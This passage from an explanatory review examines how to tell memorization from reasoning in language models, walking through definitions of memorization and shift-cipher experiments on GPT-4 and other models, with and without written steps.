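# Memorization and reasoning in the same language model

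## What memorizing and reasoning mean, and how experiments tell them apart

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. These models can reproduce passages of their training text word for word. They can also solve problems whose answers appear nowhere in that text. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts that in May 2026 a reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Most everyday use falls between these two cases. When a model answers a school algebra question correctly, it may have worked the answer out, or its training text may have included that question or many similar ones. The answer looks the same either way, so researchers need indirect ways to tell how the model produced it.

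### The stages of training

A model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might follow. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model's weights, usually billions of numbers, are learned in training and stay fixed in use, so they contain anything the model retains from its training text. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, and they reflect what the model is doing with that input.

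*The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from Georgetown University's CSET, describes pretraining as learning to predict the next word. The network assigns probabilities to the next token in real text, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. Nothing in this procedure favors working out an answer over storing it. The network can reliably predict the next word in a line of a well-known poem only by storing the poem, but for a page of additions, learning to add takes far less room than storing every possible sum.

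Later training stages build on the pretrained network. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for a family of models whose training text is public. The models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on another 100 billion that focused on mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then on 50 or 100 billion more to prepare them for long documents. They were then fine-tuned, which means trained further on a chosen set of examples. In fine-tuning, the examples are usually pairs of prompts and good responses, and the model still learns by predicting the next token (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026).

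In reasoning training, the model writes a chain of thought (intermediate steps before the final answer), and a simple program checks the answer. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics or coding problem and 0 for anything else. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model's weights to make the kind of text that led to a reward more likely.

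In practice the training stages overlap, which makes comparisons between models harder to interpret. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a pipeline that began with fine-tuning on thousands of worked examples in a conversational style, moved to reinforcement learning, returned to fine-tuning, and ended with more reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues put written-out reasoning into the Olmo 3 training text before fine-tuning began. A difference between an ordinary model and a reasoning-trained one may therefore come from the rewards or from the extra examples of reasoning that one of them was trained on.

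### Three working definitions of memorization

The oldest test is for verbatim memorization, which means reproducing a training passage word for word, or nearly so. A model does this when it continues "To be, or not to be" with "that is the question." Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, applied the test to the first 50 tokens of every document in a training set. They gave the model 25 of those tokens and checked whether it produced the other 25 exactly. A model with 1.6 billion weights did so for 151,598 passages.

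A different definition turns on cause. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, count a document as memorized if the model predicts it well only when the document was in the training set. Their score for a document x is a difference between two averages:

mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x)

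Accuracy here is the share of tokens in x that a model predicts correctly. To estimate the score, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on each of three text collections, giving every model a random quarter of the documents. An old news item printed in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it were 65 percentage points more accurate on its tokens than the other models. An automatically generated article about stock options scored only 0.04. The collection contained many near-copies of that article about other companies, so a model that wasn't trained on the article could still learn its template from them.

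Researchers who study problem solving often use a third definition, which rests on what happens after a perturbation, a small change to a problem that alters its answer or wording but not the method needed to solve it. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, compare a model with a student who has practiced a set of exam problems without grasping the principle, and who fails when one of them changes slightly. Suppose that every person in a puzzle either always lies or always tells the truth, and that a model correctly names the liars. The experimenter now replaces one person's statement, so that somebody else must be lying. If the model solved the original and cannot solve the new version, its success counts as memorized. (The memorization score that Xie and colleagues derive from this, LiMem, is the share of all puzzles that a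 model solves in their original form but not consistently after a perturbation.)

These definitions can classify the same answer differently. The string "7 × 8 = 56" appears in many training documents, so if a model completes it, the verbatim test counts it as memorized. Removing any one of those documents would change nothing, so the counterfactual score is close to zero. If the model also answers 7 × 9 correctly, the perturbation test finds no memorization either, although the model may have stored the whole multiplication table.

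Liu and colleagues tested whether a language model can complete a passage word for word without having been trained on it. They deleted the passages that their model had completed, trained a new model from scratch on the remaining text, and found that it still completed up to about 40% of the deleted passages word for word. Many of these had near-duplicates that the filter had missed. Others could be completed without any copy in the training data, such as a passage that counts upward in Roman numerals. When a much stricter filter removed any text sharing even five consecutive tokens with a target passage, the figure fell to about 1%, and predictable patterns made up more of what remained. The 40% figure therefore mostly reflects how much near-duplicate text exact deletion leaves behind. The remaining 1% is better evidence that a model can generate a passage that was not in its training data,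 though only a simple one.

Common phrases cause a related confusion. After the words "The murder was committed by", a model may well produce "John Doe", and the full sentence may well occur in its training text. But "John Doe" is a likely continuation in many places. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, make the point with Bayes' rule. For an opening p and a continuation s,

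P(s | p) = P(p | s) · P(s) / P(p)

and the left side can be large merely because P(s) is. They therefore divide P(s | p) by P(s), which they estimate by trying the same continuation after many other openings. Between 55% and 90% of the sequences that the verbatim test had labeled as memorized, in the largest models of two families, failed this stricter test. The comparison with the counterfactual definition is thinner, a correlation of 0.71 over 50 sequences in a small model. The quantity P(s) is close to what later experiments vary under the name output probability: how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text, whatever the question.

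Reproduction that counts as memorization has several sources. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) distinguishes reciting heavily repeated text, reconstructing predictable templates, and recollecting passages that appeared only a few times in the training data. A survey by Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), *Beyond the Black Box*, adds what some researchers call mosaic memory, in which a model pieces a passage together from training texts that partly overlap with it. Mosaic memory looks a little like generalization, which means answering correctly on cases that were not in the training data.

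### What counts as reasoning

In ordinary usage, reasoning means reaching a sound conclusion through steps that follow from one another. This is hard to test from outside because a model can write plausible steps that had little to do with its answer. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 experiment from computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University in which replacing correct written steps with wrong or irrelevant ones did not lower a model's performance on a formal task. This report therefore uses an operational definition, under which a model reasons to the extent that it applies a procedure that also works on cases it has not seen.

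Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, define reasoning more strictly, as a search in which each step, and the decision to stop, depends on the results so far. A network that answers without writing out any steps passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it cannot carry out a search of unlimited length. They conclude that evaluators should judge the written steps as well as the final answer. Their definition suits hard problems that have no set procedure. But it would exclude, by definition alone, some of the behavior in question, such as a network correctly adding two unfamiliar numbers in a single pass, so the looser definition is more useful for comparing experiments.

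Reasoning in this sense still depends on memory. Someone who adds 47 and 38 on paper must remember that 7 and 8 make 15 and remember to carry the one. A model that decodes a message by counting through the alphabet must have stored the order of the letters. Knowing that a model used stored facts to produce an answer is therefore little help in deciding whether it reasoned. An experiment has to determine whether the model retrieved the answer itself or only the facts it needed to work the answer out.

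Problems can also be unseen to different degrees. Nwadike and colleagues imagine one model that has read three school mathematics problems of a certain type and another that has read 10,000. Solving a fourth problem may take the first model real work. The next problem is also new to the second model, but familiarity with the type may be enough to solve it.

### Three hypotheses

Since before language models existed, linguists and cognitive scientists have disputed whether rules and stored exceptions need separate machinery. English speakers, for example, turn "jump" into "jumped" by rule but have to remember that "go" becomes "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) connects this debate to present-day networks. The debate leads to three hypotheses about language models.

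Under the separate-routes hypothesis, a network contains one mechanism that looks up stored answers and another that carries out procedures. Both can act on the same question, and the output depends on which contributes more. Under the switch hypothesis, a model also has two ways of answering but uses only one at a time, depending on cues in the question. Xie and colleagues use this language when they describe models switching between memorization and reasoning from puzzle to puzzle. Under the continuum hypothesis, memorization and reasoning differ only in degree. Every answer draws on training examples, some on a few near-copies and others on a loose resemblance to thousands of texts. Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval" is a version of this view. He places what reasoning models do between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching.

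| Hypothesis | Accuracy on common and rare variants | Errors | Damage to part of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate routes | Stored answers lift common variants; rare ones fall to the level that the procedure reaches alone | Two distinct kinds: stored answers to some other question, and slips in the procedure | Damage in one place harms recall and spares the procedure; damage elsewhere does the reverse |
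| Switch | Look-alikes of common problems do worse than problems that are plainly unfamiliar | The complete familiar answer, given to a question that only looks familiar | Damage to the selecting part changes which mode runs and leaves both modes usable |
| Continuum | Accuracy declines smoothly as variants become rarer | Near misses that drift toward common answers | Damage harms both together, and rare variants suffer first |

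The predictions are harder to tell apart than they look in a table. If a switch flips at a different point for each question, averaging over many questions produces a smooth curve that resembles a continuum. Disabling parts of a network can also give ambiguous results, because weak abilities tend to fail first whichever part is disabled. Losing rare variants would therefore not by itself establish separate routes. Damage in two places with opposite effects would be much stronger evidence.

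A single network may use more than one mechanism. Farné and colleagues analyzed simple mathematical learners on artificial data in which some of the labels, one in ten in their main illustration, were random "facts" and the rest followed a hidden rule. A plain linear learner could not do well on both, because settings that improved its recall of the facts made it worse at applying the rule. Some learners with far more capacity fitted nearly all the random labels and still applied the rule to new cases. In these, one component of the representation aligned with the rule while the others fitted the exceptions. The learners are much simpler than a language model, so the result shows only that training one network on everything at once can leave it with separable parts.

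*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) tracked the geometry of models' internal representations during training and found that they shifted smoothly from generalization toward memorization. This is evidence for a gradual boundary over the course of training, but a finished model could still handle two questions in sharply different ways.

### Why one accuracy figure cannot decide

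*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) shows how an average score can mislead. The researchers collected 30 riddles and altered each one to remove its trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, three days after Friday. Nine language models averaged 67.9% over both sets, and 100 human participants averaged 65.8%. But the models scored 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions, while the humans scored 50.5% and 80.5%.

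The experimenters also gave the models the first 40% of each original riddle and measured how closely they reproduced the rest. When models reproduced a riddle more closely, their odds of solving it were higher (by a factor of 1.43) and their odds of solving its altered twin were lower (by a factor of 0.76). That pattern fits a switch triggered by familiar wording, but it fits separate routes equally well if the stored answer overrides the literal one. The alteration is also larger than a perturbation in the strict sense, because it changes the kind of thinking the question requires. All nine models answered without an extended chain of thought.

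Two models can also get the same score on a single type of problem through different processes. Suppose one model has stored the answers to 70% of the puzzles in a test and cannot solve the others. Another uses noisy reasoning, which means it follows the right procedure with some chance of error at each step. If each puzzle takes five steps and this model gets each step right 93% of the time, it also scores about 70%, since 0.93⁵ is about 0.70. On new puzzles of the same length, the second model would still score about 70%, but the first would score zero. On puzzles with ten steps, the second model would score about 48%.

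A researcher who sees accuracy fall on rare variants of a task therefore has to rule out other causes. Task frequency, meaning how often a variant appears in a model's training text, tends to go together with difficulty, since people write more about easy versions of a task than about hard ones. It can also go together with output probability, because familiar questions often have familiar phrases as answers. If all three change at once, accuracy might drop because the model lacked examples, because the task takes more steps, or merely because the answer is unusual. Experimenters separate these causes by varying one factor while holding the other two fixed. This is why several of the studies use artificial tasks such as shift ciphers, codes that replace each letter with one a set number of places later in the alphabet. If accuracy varies with frequency at equal difficulty, that suggests the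 model depends on stored examples, while a decline with each added step suggests noisy reasoning. If accuracy on the same task rises when the correct answer is a more ordinary sentence, the model is relying on the likelihood of the text itself.

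## Decoding ciphers without written steps: common shifts and rare ones

Much of the work on task frequency builds on *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) by McCoy, Yao and colleagues, which studies how training shapes the mistakes language models make. (Autoregression is another name for next-word prediction.) One of the paper's main test cases is the shift cipher, which anyone can decode by hand.

Take the coded word "Ygnn" and a shift of 2. Counting back two places from each letter turns Y into W, g into e, and each n into l, so the word is "Well". With a shift of 13, the code for the same word is "Jryy". Counting back 13 places from J runs past A, so the count continues from Z and again ends at W. If the letters are numbered from 0 for a to 25 for z, the rule for any shift k is

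original letter = (coded letter − k) mod 26

where "mod 26" means wrapping around the alphabet. There are 25 possible shifts, and the procedure is the same for all of them. A person who has understood it for one shift can decode the others, though large shifts take more counting.

Some of the 25 shifts are much more common online than others. Members of puzzle forums write hints in rot-13 so that nobody reads them by accident. Tutorials tend to use rot-1, because it is the simplest case, or rot-3, because Julius Caesar used it. To estimate the frequencies, McCoy and colleagues searched C4, a large public collection of web text, for phrases such as "Caesar cipher" and "rot-13". They checked the results by hand, since some matches had nothing to do with ciphers (ROT2 is also the name of a gene), and counted the documents that discussed each shift. Rot-13 was about 60 times as common as rot-2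 and more than 100 times as common as rot-12.

### Accuracy at each shift

The researchers tested the June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In each prompt, they named the shift, explained how it works and gave "Stay here!" as an example in both code and plain English, then asked the model to decode a message. They used the same 100 news sentences for every shift, averaging 99 characters, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the original exactly.

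GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences at rot-1, 76% at rot-3 and 51% at rot-13. It decoded less than 3% at every other shift, including 2% at rot-2. GPT-3.5 decoded 21% at rot-13 and none at any other shift. In one example, GPT-4 recovered "Well, if they don't come, so be it" from rot-13 but decoded the rot-2 version as "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it."

To compare rot-13 with rot-2, McCoy and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates how several factors each affect the odds of a correct answer. Besides the shift, they included the length of the text and the probability that GPT-2, an older model, assigned to the coded message and to its solution. The effect of the shift remained significant for both GPT-4 (p < 10⁻⁷) and GPT-3.5 (p < 0.01). GPT-4's gap of 49 percentage points was already too large to plausibly be due to chance, so the regression is more useful for ruling out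 differences in the text.

The amount of counting doesn't explain the pattern either. Rot-2 takes less counting than rot-3, and fewer of its letters wrap around the alphabet. Rot-25 is an even clearer case, because counting back 25 places is the same as counting forward one. A model with a general grasp of the cipher might notice this shortcut, yet GPT-4 scored below 3% on rot-25 too.

Scoring whole sentences exaggerates the drop. A model that decodes each word independently and gets 96% of words right will decode about 52% of 16-word sentences perfectly, but at 80% of words it will decode only about 3%. GPT-4's answer about the cake has half its words right and still counts as a complete failure. At some shifts, however, the model's responses were far from correct. McCoy and colleagues counted the single-character edits needed to turn each response into the correct one, and the average was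 3.4 at rot-13 and 68.4 at rot-10. Noisy reasoning would leave most of the letters correct, so it poorly describes what happened at rot-10.

The successes are unlikely to be verbatim memorization, since few of these news sentences can have appeared online in rot-13. A model could decode new sentences by storing a table of which letter stands for which in rot-13, but that table wouldn't help it decode rot-12. GPT-4's scores are fairly consistent with this explanation, because it generalized to new sentences but hardly at all to new shifts.

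The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. It also replaced rot-2 with rot-12 in the main comparison with rot-13, so the two shifts were almost equal in size. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 all did significantly better on rot-13, while the other two models scored near zero throughout. Claude 3 also did well on some rare shifts, which McCoy and colleagues take as a sign of a more general decoding strategy, but its accuracy still spiked at 13.

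All these accuracy figures are now dated, because they were measured on models from 2023 and early 2024 that answered without writing out their steps. Even GPT-4 did considerably better when it wrote them out.

### Common and rare versions of other tasks

Ciphers are unusual text, so the 2023 study also paired common and rare versions of more ordinary tasks. Pig Latin, a children's language game, moves the opening consonants of a word to the end and adds "-ay", so "frogs" becomes "ogsfray". The researchers invented a rare version that adds "-uv" instead.

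| Task | Common version | Rare version | GPT-4 accuracy, common | GPT-4 accuracy, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | rot-13 | rot-2 | 51% | 2% |
| Applying a linear function | (9/5)x + 32 | (7/5)x + 31 | 33% | 0% |
| Forming an acronym | First letter of each word | Second letter of each word | 76% | 3% |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical order | Reverse alphabetical order | 80% | 32% |
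| Translating into an invented language | Pig Latin, "-ay" | Invented version, "-uv" | 39% | 13% |

The common linear function converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, while the rare one has no everyday use. The two functions give different answers for the same inputs, so McCoy and colleagues also ran a version with matching answers. In that version, GPT-4 scored 44% on the common function and 0% on the rare one.

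Sorting numbers served as a control for alphabetical sorting. In C4, the phrase "in alphabetical order" is about 150 times as common as "in reverse alphabetical order", but for numbers "in descending order" is only about 1.5 times as common as "in ascending order". If reverse order were hard in itself, GPT-4 should also have done worse at sorting numbers in descending order, but it scored 80% on descending lists and 82% on ascending ones.

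Pig Latin also allows a finer comparison, because its speakers disagree about words that begin with a vowel. In the Pile, another large text collection, the researchers found 68 descriptions of a version that adds "-way" to such words, 46 of "-ay", 26 of "-yay" and 8 of "-hay". GPT-4's accuracy at translating into these versions rose with their frequency, from 23% to 42%. The counts are small, and frequency had no reliable effect when GPT-4 translated back into English. Still, the versions treat most words identically, so one is unlikely to be much harder than another.

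### When the answer is an unlikely sentence

The correct answers were the same for every shift in the earlier comparison, so output probability could not have caused the differences. To study the effect of output probability, McCoy and colleagues kept the cipher at rot-13 and changed the sentences. The first set contained ordinary news sentences, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" For the second set, they replaced some words with less likely ones of the same length ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"). They made a third set by shuffling the words of the second.

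GPT-4's accuracy fell from 51% on the ordinary sentences to 13% on the shuffled ones. The coded messages were about equally improbable in all three sets, so the difference came from how probable the answers were. GPT-4 showed the same pattern when reversing the order of the words in a list, scoring 97% if the result was an ordinary sentence and 53% if it was a jumble.

A further test changed a single word to make the correct answer less plausible. When the correct answer ended with "a bridge of their owl", GPT-4 wrote "own". Across 100 such sentences, both GPT models produced the more plausible sentence more often than the correct one. A letter table applied mechanically would decode "owl" as easily as "own", so expectations about English also affected the answers.

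### The argument from training

McCoy and colleagues derived these effects from next-word prediction. A model trained on this objective should answer a coded message with the output that has the highest P(output | input). By Bayes' rule, that is the output that maximizes

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well an answer fits the coded message, and the second is the output probability. Only one sentence fits a given message at a known shift, so the first factor should be zero for every other sentence, and the second should make no difference. But a trained network's estimates are rarely exact. Suppose a model's first factor is 0.99 for "owl" and 0.01 for "own", and its output probability at the end of that sentence is 1,000 times as high for "own". The product of the two factors is then about ten times as large for "own", so the model favors the wrong word even though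 its first factor is almost exactly right.

The 2024 version uses the same argument to explain why task frequency matters. A model trained on few examples of a shift estimates the first factor badly, so the second has more influence. In the extreme case, the coded message hardly affects the output, and the model produces text that is likely in any context, such as a famous quotation. GPT-4 did this with rot-10 when it decoded a sentence about a university professor as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

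The argument persuasively explains why both effects appear, and it predicted the kind of error as well as the drop in accuracy. It is less informative about the mechanism. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that a model computes the two factors separately, and they acknowledge that any system that learns statistically would probably do worse on rare tasks. These results could come from a network with separate routes for recall and for following a procedure, or from one in which the two differ only in degree.

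### How far to trust the frequency counts

OpenAI has not published the training data for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so C4 is a stand-in. The counts also include documents that mention a shift but contain no coded text. McCoy and colleagues tried searching for coded words directly but found too many false matches. For example, moving each letter of "stop" back one place gives "rsno", which is also an abbreviation for the Royal Scottish National Orchestra.

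Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in C4, yet GPT-4 did better on rot-1 and rot-3. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained a different mix of forums and tutorials. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. The C4 counts correctly predict which three shifts GPT-4 could decode, but not their order of accuracy.

Common versions of a task may also be easier for reasons unrelated to frequency. Applying rot-13 twice restores the original text, so a model has only 13 letter swaps to learn and gets the right answer even if it confuses encoding with decoding. Second-letter acronyms may be harder than first-letter ones for a system that reads words in chunks, although GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of words correctly in a separate test. Neither reason explains the whole pattern, since GPT-4 did best on rot-1, which lacks the symmetry of rot-13.

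The temperature function is a cleaner test because the arithmetic can stay the same while the context changes. Both GPT models applied (9/5)x + 32 more accurately when the prompt described it as a conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, even for inputs such as 731, which people rarely convert. An uninformative opening sentence also improved accuracy, but by less, so part of the gain was unrelated to temperature.

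Two later studies extend the comparison. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested a method that generates a strategy for a task and adds it to the prompt. The method helped more on rare shifts than on common ones, possibly because the strategy explained how to wrap around the alphabet, though rare shifts also left more room to improve. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025), the reasoning model o4-mini outperformed GPT-4o, particularly on Atbash, a less common cipher that swaps a with z, b with y and so on. The two models differ in more than their reasoning training, so this comparison alone can't show that reasoning training caused the gap.

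### Preferences among shifts when there is no message

In McCoy and colleagues' tests, the prompt always stated the shift. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) tested which shift a model favors when no shift is correct. They generated 200 random strings of letters, told the model that each was text encrypted with a Caesar cipher, and asked for the shift as a number from 0 to 25.

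For each string i, the researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to every possible answer. They expressed these as a vector yᵢ of log-ratios, which compare each shift with one reference shift. They then looked for a single vector of preferences, u, that minimizes

(1/2σ²) Σ ‖yᵢ − u‖² + (τ/2) ‖u‖²

where σ² is the amount of random variation between prompts. The first term keeps u close to the model's answers, and the second, whose strength is τ, pulls it gently toward equal preference for all shifts. With random strings the result is close to a simple average. Converting u back into probabilities gives the model's prior, its preference before any evidence.

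All three small models tested had uneven priors over the shifts. Google's Gemma 3 models, with about 1 billion and 4 billion weights, favored low shifts, and the larger one concentrated its probability on a single shift. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this may reflect Caesar's traditional shift of 3. Meta's Llama 3.2, with about 3 billion weights, spread its probability more widely and gave more of it to high shifts.

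This is direct evidence of built-in preferences, but it is only loosely related to the decoding results. The words "Caesar cipher" in the prompt may suggest 3, and a model may favor some numbers over others whatever the question. The preferences also don't closely follow the C4 counts, which would favor 13. Naming a likely shift is also a different task from decoding a message whose shift is known.

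### People also reason better about familiar things

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) argue in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* that if a model isn't reasoning because its accuracy depends on familiarity, then people don't reason either. People respond differently to invalid arguments that have the same form. Told that all students read and that some people who read also write essays, many people accept that some students write essays. Far fewer accept that some students are professors when told that all students read and that some people who read are professors.

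The researchers gave people and several language models new problems of this kind. Both were more accurate when real-world knowledge favored the logically correct verdict. The researchers also used the Wason selection task, in which participants see four cards and choose which to turn over to test a rule. If the cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other, the correct choices are D and 7. People find this hard, but they do better when the rule concerns something familiar, such as the legal drinking age. In this experiment, even the slowest 15% of participants, who were the most accurate, beat chance only on the realistic rules. The models also tended to do better on those rules. On much simpler inferences, familiar content did not significantly affect the accuracy of people or models.

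The published version, *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, reports similar effects in newer Gemini models. It also reports that when they made errors, people more often chose the two cards named in the rule, while models more often chose a card the rule did not cover.

Lampinen and colleagues conclude that abstract reasoning may be a matter of degree and sensitive to content in both people and models. They also suggest that a single network may learn to choose between an intuitive answer and a logical one depending on context, which resembles the switch hypothesis. Their objection refutes any argument that treats sensitivity to familiar material as proof that a system cannot reason.

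The comparison with people is a weaker defense of GPT-4's cipher decoding. A conclusion's believability is closer to output probability than to task frequency, because it depends on the content of the problem, while the form stays the same. In the cipher experiment, the sentences stayed the same and only the shift changed, yet accuracy fell from 82% at rot-1 to 2% at rot-2. McCoy and colleagues did not test people on the 25 shifts, but they expect people would show smaller gaps, since a person can keep track of a count and apply the same method to any shift. A person can also work through the message on paper one letter at a time, whereas GPT-4 had to answer without writing anything down first.

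## Decoding ciphers with written steps: three influences on one answer

When GPT-4 writes out the letters one at a time, its accuracy on rare shifts rises from almost zero but remains far from perfect. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tried to explain both the improvement and the remaining errors. They used single words instead of sentences so they could check every written letter, and tested all 25 shifts on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B, none of which had reasoning training.

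Every word had seven letters, which GPT-4 read as a three-letter token followed by a four-letter token, so differences in how the model splits up words couldn't affect the results. The researchers scored candidate words by the log probability that GPT-2 gave them after "The word is", then took the 150 words nearest to each of five evenly spaced points on that scale. The most likely group includes "mariner", "shrines" and "paywall", while the least likely consists of strings such as "xcbrouw" and "levjspx". The researchers tested the models on 100 words from each group and kept the other 50 for checking their statistical analysis.

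### Four prompts, one of them without letters

The standard prompt described the cipher and gave one solved example, in which "fgnl" is rot-13 for "stay". A letter-by-letter prompt added the steps: f becomes s, g becomes t, n becomes a, l becomes y. Another prompt supplied a numbered alphabet and a formula, so that f is 5, (5 − 13) mod 26 is 18, and 18 is s. The fourth prompt gave GPT-4 only a sequence of numbers, such as 5, 6, 13, 11, and asked it to move each one back 13 places with the same formula.

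GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts with the standard prompt and averaged 32% with letter-by-letter steps. It was nearly perfect on the number sequences, and most of its few failures were answers it didn't finish within the length limit.

The number task has the same structure as the cipher, so GPT-4 could do the arithmetic. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that it wasn't using purely symbolic reasoning, meaning the exact application of rules, on the letters, because it would then have decoded the words perfectly too. They also think the rise to 32% is too large for simple memorization to explain.

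The two tasks also differ in how much of the work GPT-4 writes out. With numbers it writes out each subtraction, but with letters it has to get from f to s in one step, so any counting happens inside the network. The prompt with the numbered alphabet falls between the two, because GPT-4 decodes letters but still writes out the subtraction. Accuracy with this prompt was higher than with plain letter-by-letter steps, but it still peaked at rot-13. The formula is no easier to apply at 13 than at 12, so something about rot-13 helped even when the prompt gave a procedure that works for any shift.

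### The accuracy curves that different processes predict

Prabhakar and colleagues predicted how accuracy would vary with the shift under four kinds of processing. Symbolic reasoning would give 100% accuracy at every shift. Pure memorization would give high accuracy at rot-13 and low accuracy at rare shifts. Probabilistic guessing, which favors likely text, would give higher accuracy on likely words than on unlikely ones. Noisy reasoning would become less accurate as the number of steps grew.

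The noisy case can be calculated. A letter in rot-k can be decoded by counting k places back or 26 − k places forward, so a model that takes the shorter way needs min(k, 26 − k) steps. If each step goes wrong with probability ε, and any error spoils the word, then for seven letters

accuracy = (1 − ε)^(7 × min(k, 26 − k))

An error rate of 1% per step gives these predictions:

| Shift | Steps per letter | Steps per word | Predicted accuracy |
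|---|---|---|---|
| rot-4 | 4 | 28 | 75% |
| rot-12 | 12 | 84 | 43% |
| rot-13 | 13 | 91 | 40% |
| rot-25 | 1 | 7 | 93% |

A model that could only count backward would need 175 steps for a rot-25 word and would get just 17% right.

GPT-4's accuracy fell between rot-1 and rot-12 and recovered at the highest shifts, as the two-way version predicts. The other two models showed similar trends. But accuracy jumped at rot-13, where the formula predicts it would be lowest. Changing the error rate would raise or lower the whole predicted curve but wouldn't put rot-13 above rot-12, so something else must explain the spike.

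GPT-4's errors also suggest that it used both directions. For rot-20 to rot-23, the researchers calculated the shift implied by each letter GPT-4 wrote, and found peaks at the correct shift and at 26 minus that shift. In rot-20, for example, U stands for A, which is 20 places back or 6 places forward. GPT-4 sometimes made mistakes like going 6 places back, which gives O.

Prabhakar and colleagues attribute the spike at rot-13 to memorization. The direction errors suggest that the symmetry of rot-13 may account for part of it, because shifting 13 places in either direction gives the same letter. If a model shifted 5% of letters the wrong way, its predicted accuracy would fall from 43% to 30% at rot-12 (0.43 × 0.95⁷) but stay at 40% at rot-13, producing a spike without any memorization. Symmetry can't be the full explanation, though, given GPT-4's high scores at rot-1 and rot-3 without written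 steps.

The gradual decline with distance fits "noisy reasoning," but it doesn't establish on its own that GPT-4 counts through the alphabet within a single written step. Nobody observed it doing so. The model's training text probably contains more about neighboring letters than about letters 12 places apart, so a network that had only stored many letter pairs might also do worse at longer distances.

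Another test varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens. On rot-13, GPT-4 scored 30% at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token, and 0.33% at temperature 1. If the model followed an exact procedure, temperature would make no difference, because the correct letter would have all the probability.

### Separating the three influences statistically

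To measure the influences together, Prabhakar and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to GPT-4's answers:

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁ log P(coded word) + β₂ log P(correct answer) + β₃ (frequency of the shift) + β₄ k + β₅ min(k, 26 − k)

The probabilities came from GPT-2 and the frequencies from the C4 counts. Every predictor except the probability of the coded word had a significant effect, with p < 10⁻¹⁵. The conclusion about output probability, frequency and the number of steps was the same in an earlier version of the paper, which left out the standalone term for k.

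The result for output probability is convincing because each shift was tested with hundreds of words. The evidence on frequency is weaker than the p-value suggests. The test covers 12,500 combinations of word and shift but only 25 shifts, and rot-13 is so much more common than the rest that the frequency term mostly distinguishes it from the other shifts. The regression therefore can't show whether rot-13 is easier because it is common or because it is symmetrical.

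### When the written letters and the final answer disagree

After writing seven letters, GPT-4 still had to put them together as a final answer, and it often wrote something else. Prabhakar and colleagues compared the steps with the answers for the most and least likely words at two shifts. Each row covers 100 words:

| Words | Shift | Steps right, answer right | Steps right, answer wrong | Steps wrong, answer right | Both wrong |
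|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | rot-4 | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| Likely | rot-13 | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| Unlikely | rot-4 | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| Unlikely | rot-13 | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

With likely words, the model wrote all the letters correctly in 26 cases at rot-4 but gave the correct final answer in 53. At rot-13, it wrote all the letters correctly in 16 cases but gave the correct answer in 70. With unlikely words, it wrote all the letters correctly in 21 cases at rot-4 and gave the correct answer in 8, while at rot-13 the counts were 16 and 26.

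The steps were about equally accurate for likely and unlikely words, so output probability seems to matter mainly when the model assembles its answer. If the steps produce the letters S, T, A, Z, the model may write "stay". This corrects the answer if the Z was a mistake, but makes it wrong if the word really was "staz". At rot-4, GPT-4 gave a wrong answer after 14 of the 21 correct chains of steps for unlikely words, but after only 7 of 26 for likely words.

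*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) contains a similar case from GPT-4o, a later model. Asked to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3, it produced a correct chain of reasoning but answered "ranker zlmqwe" instead of "rakibo zlmqwe". Both correct words are nonsense, but GPT-4o may have got the second one right because no English word is close to it.

### The case for a second path

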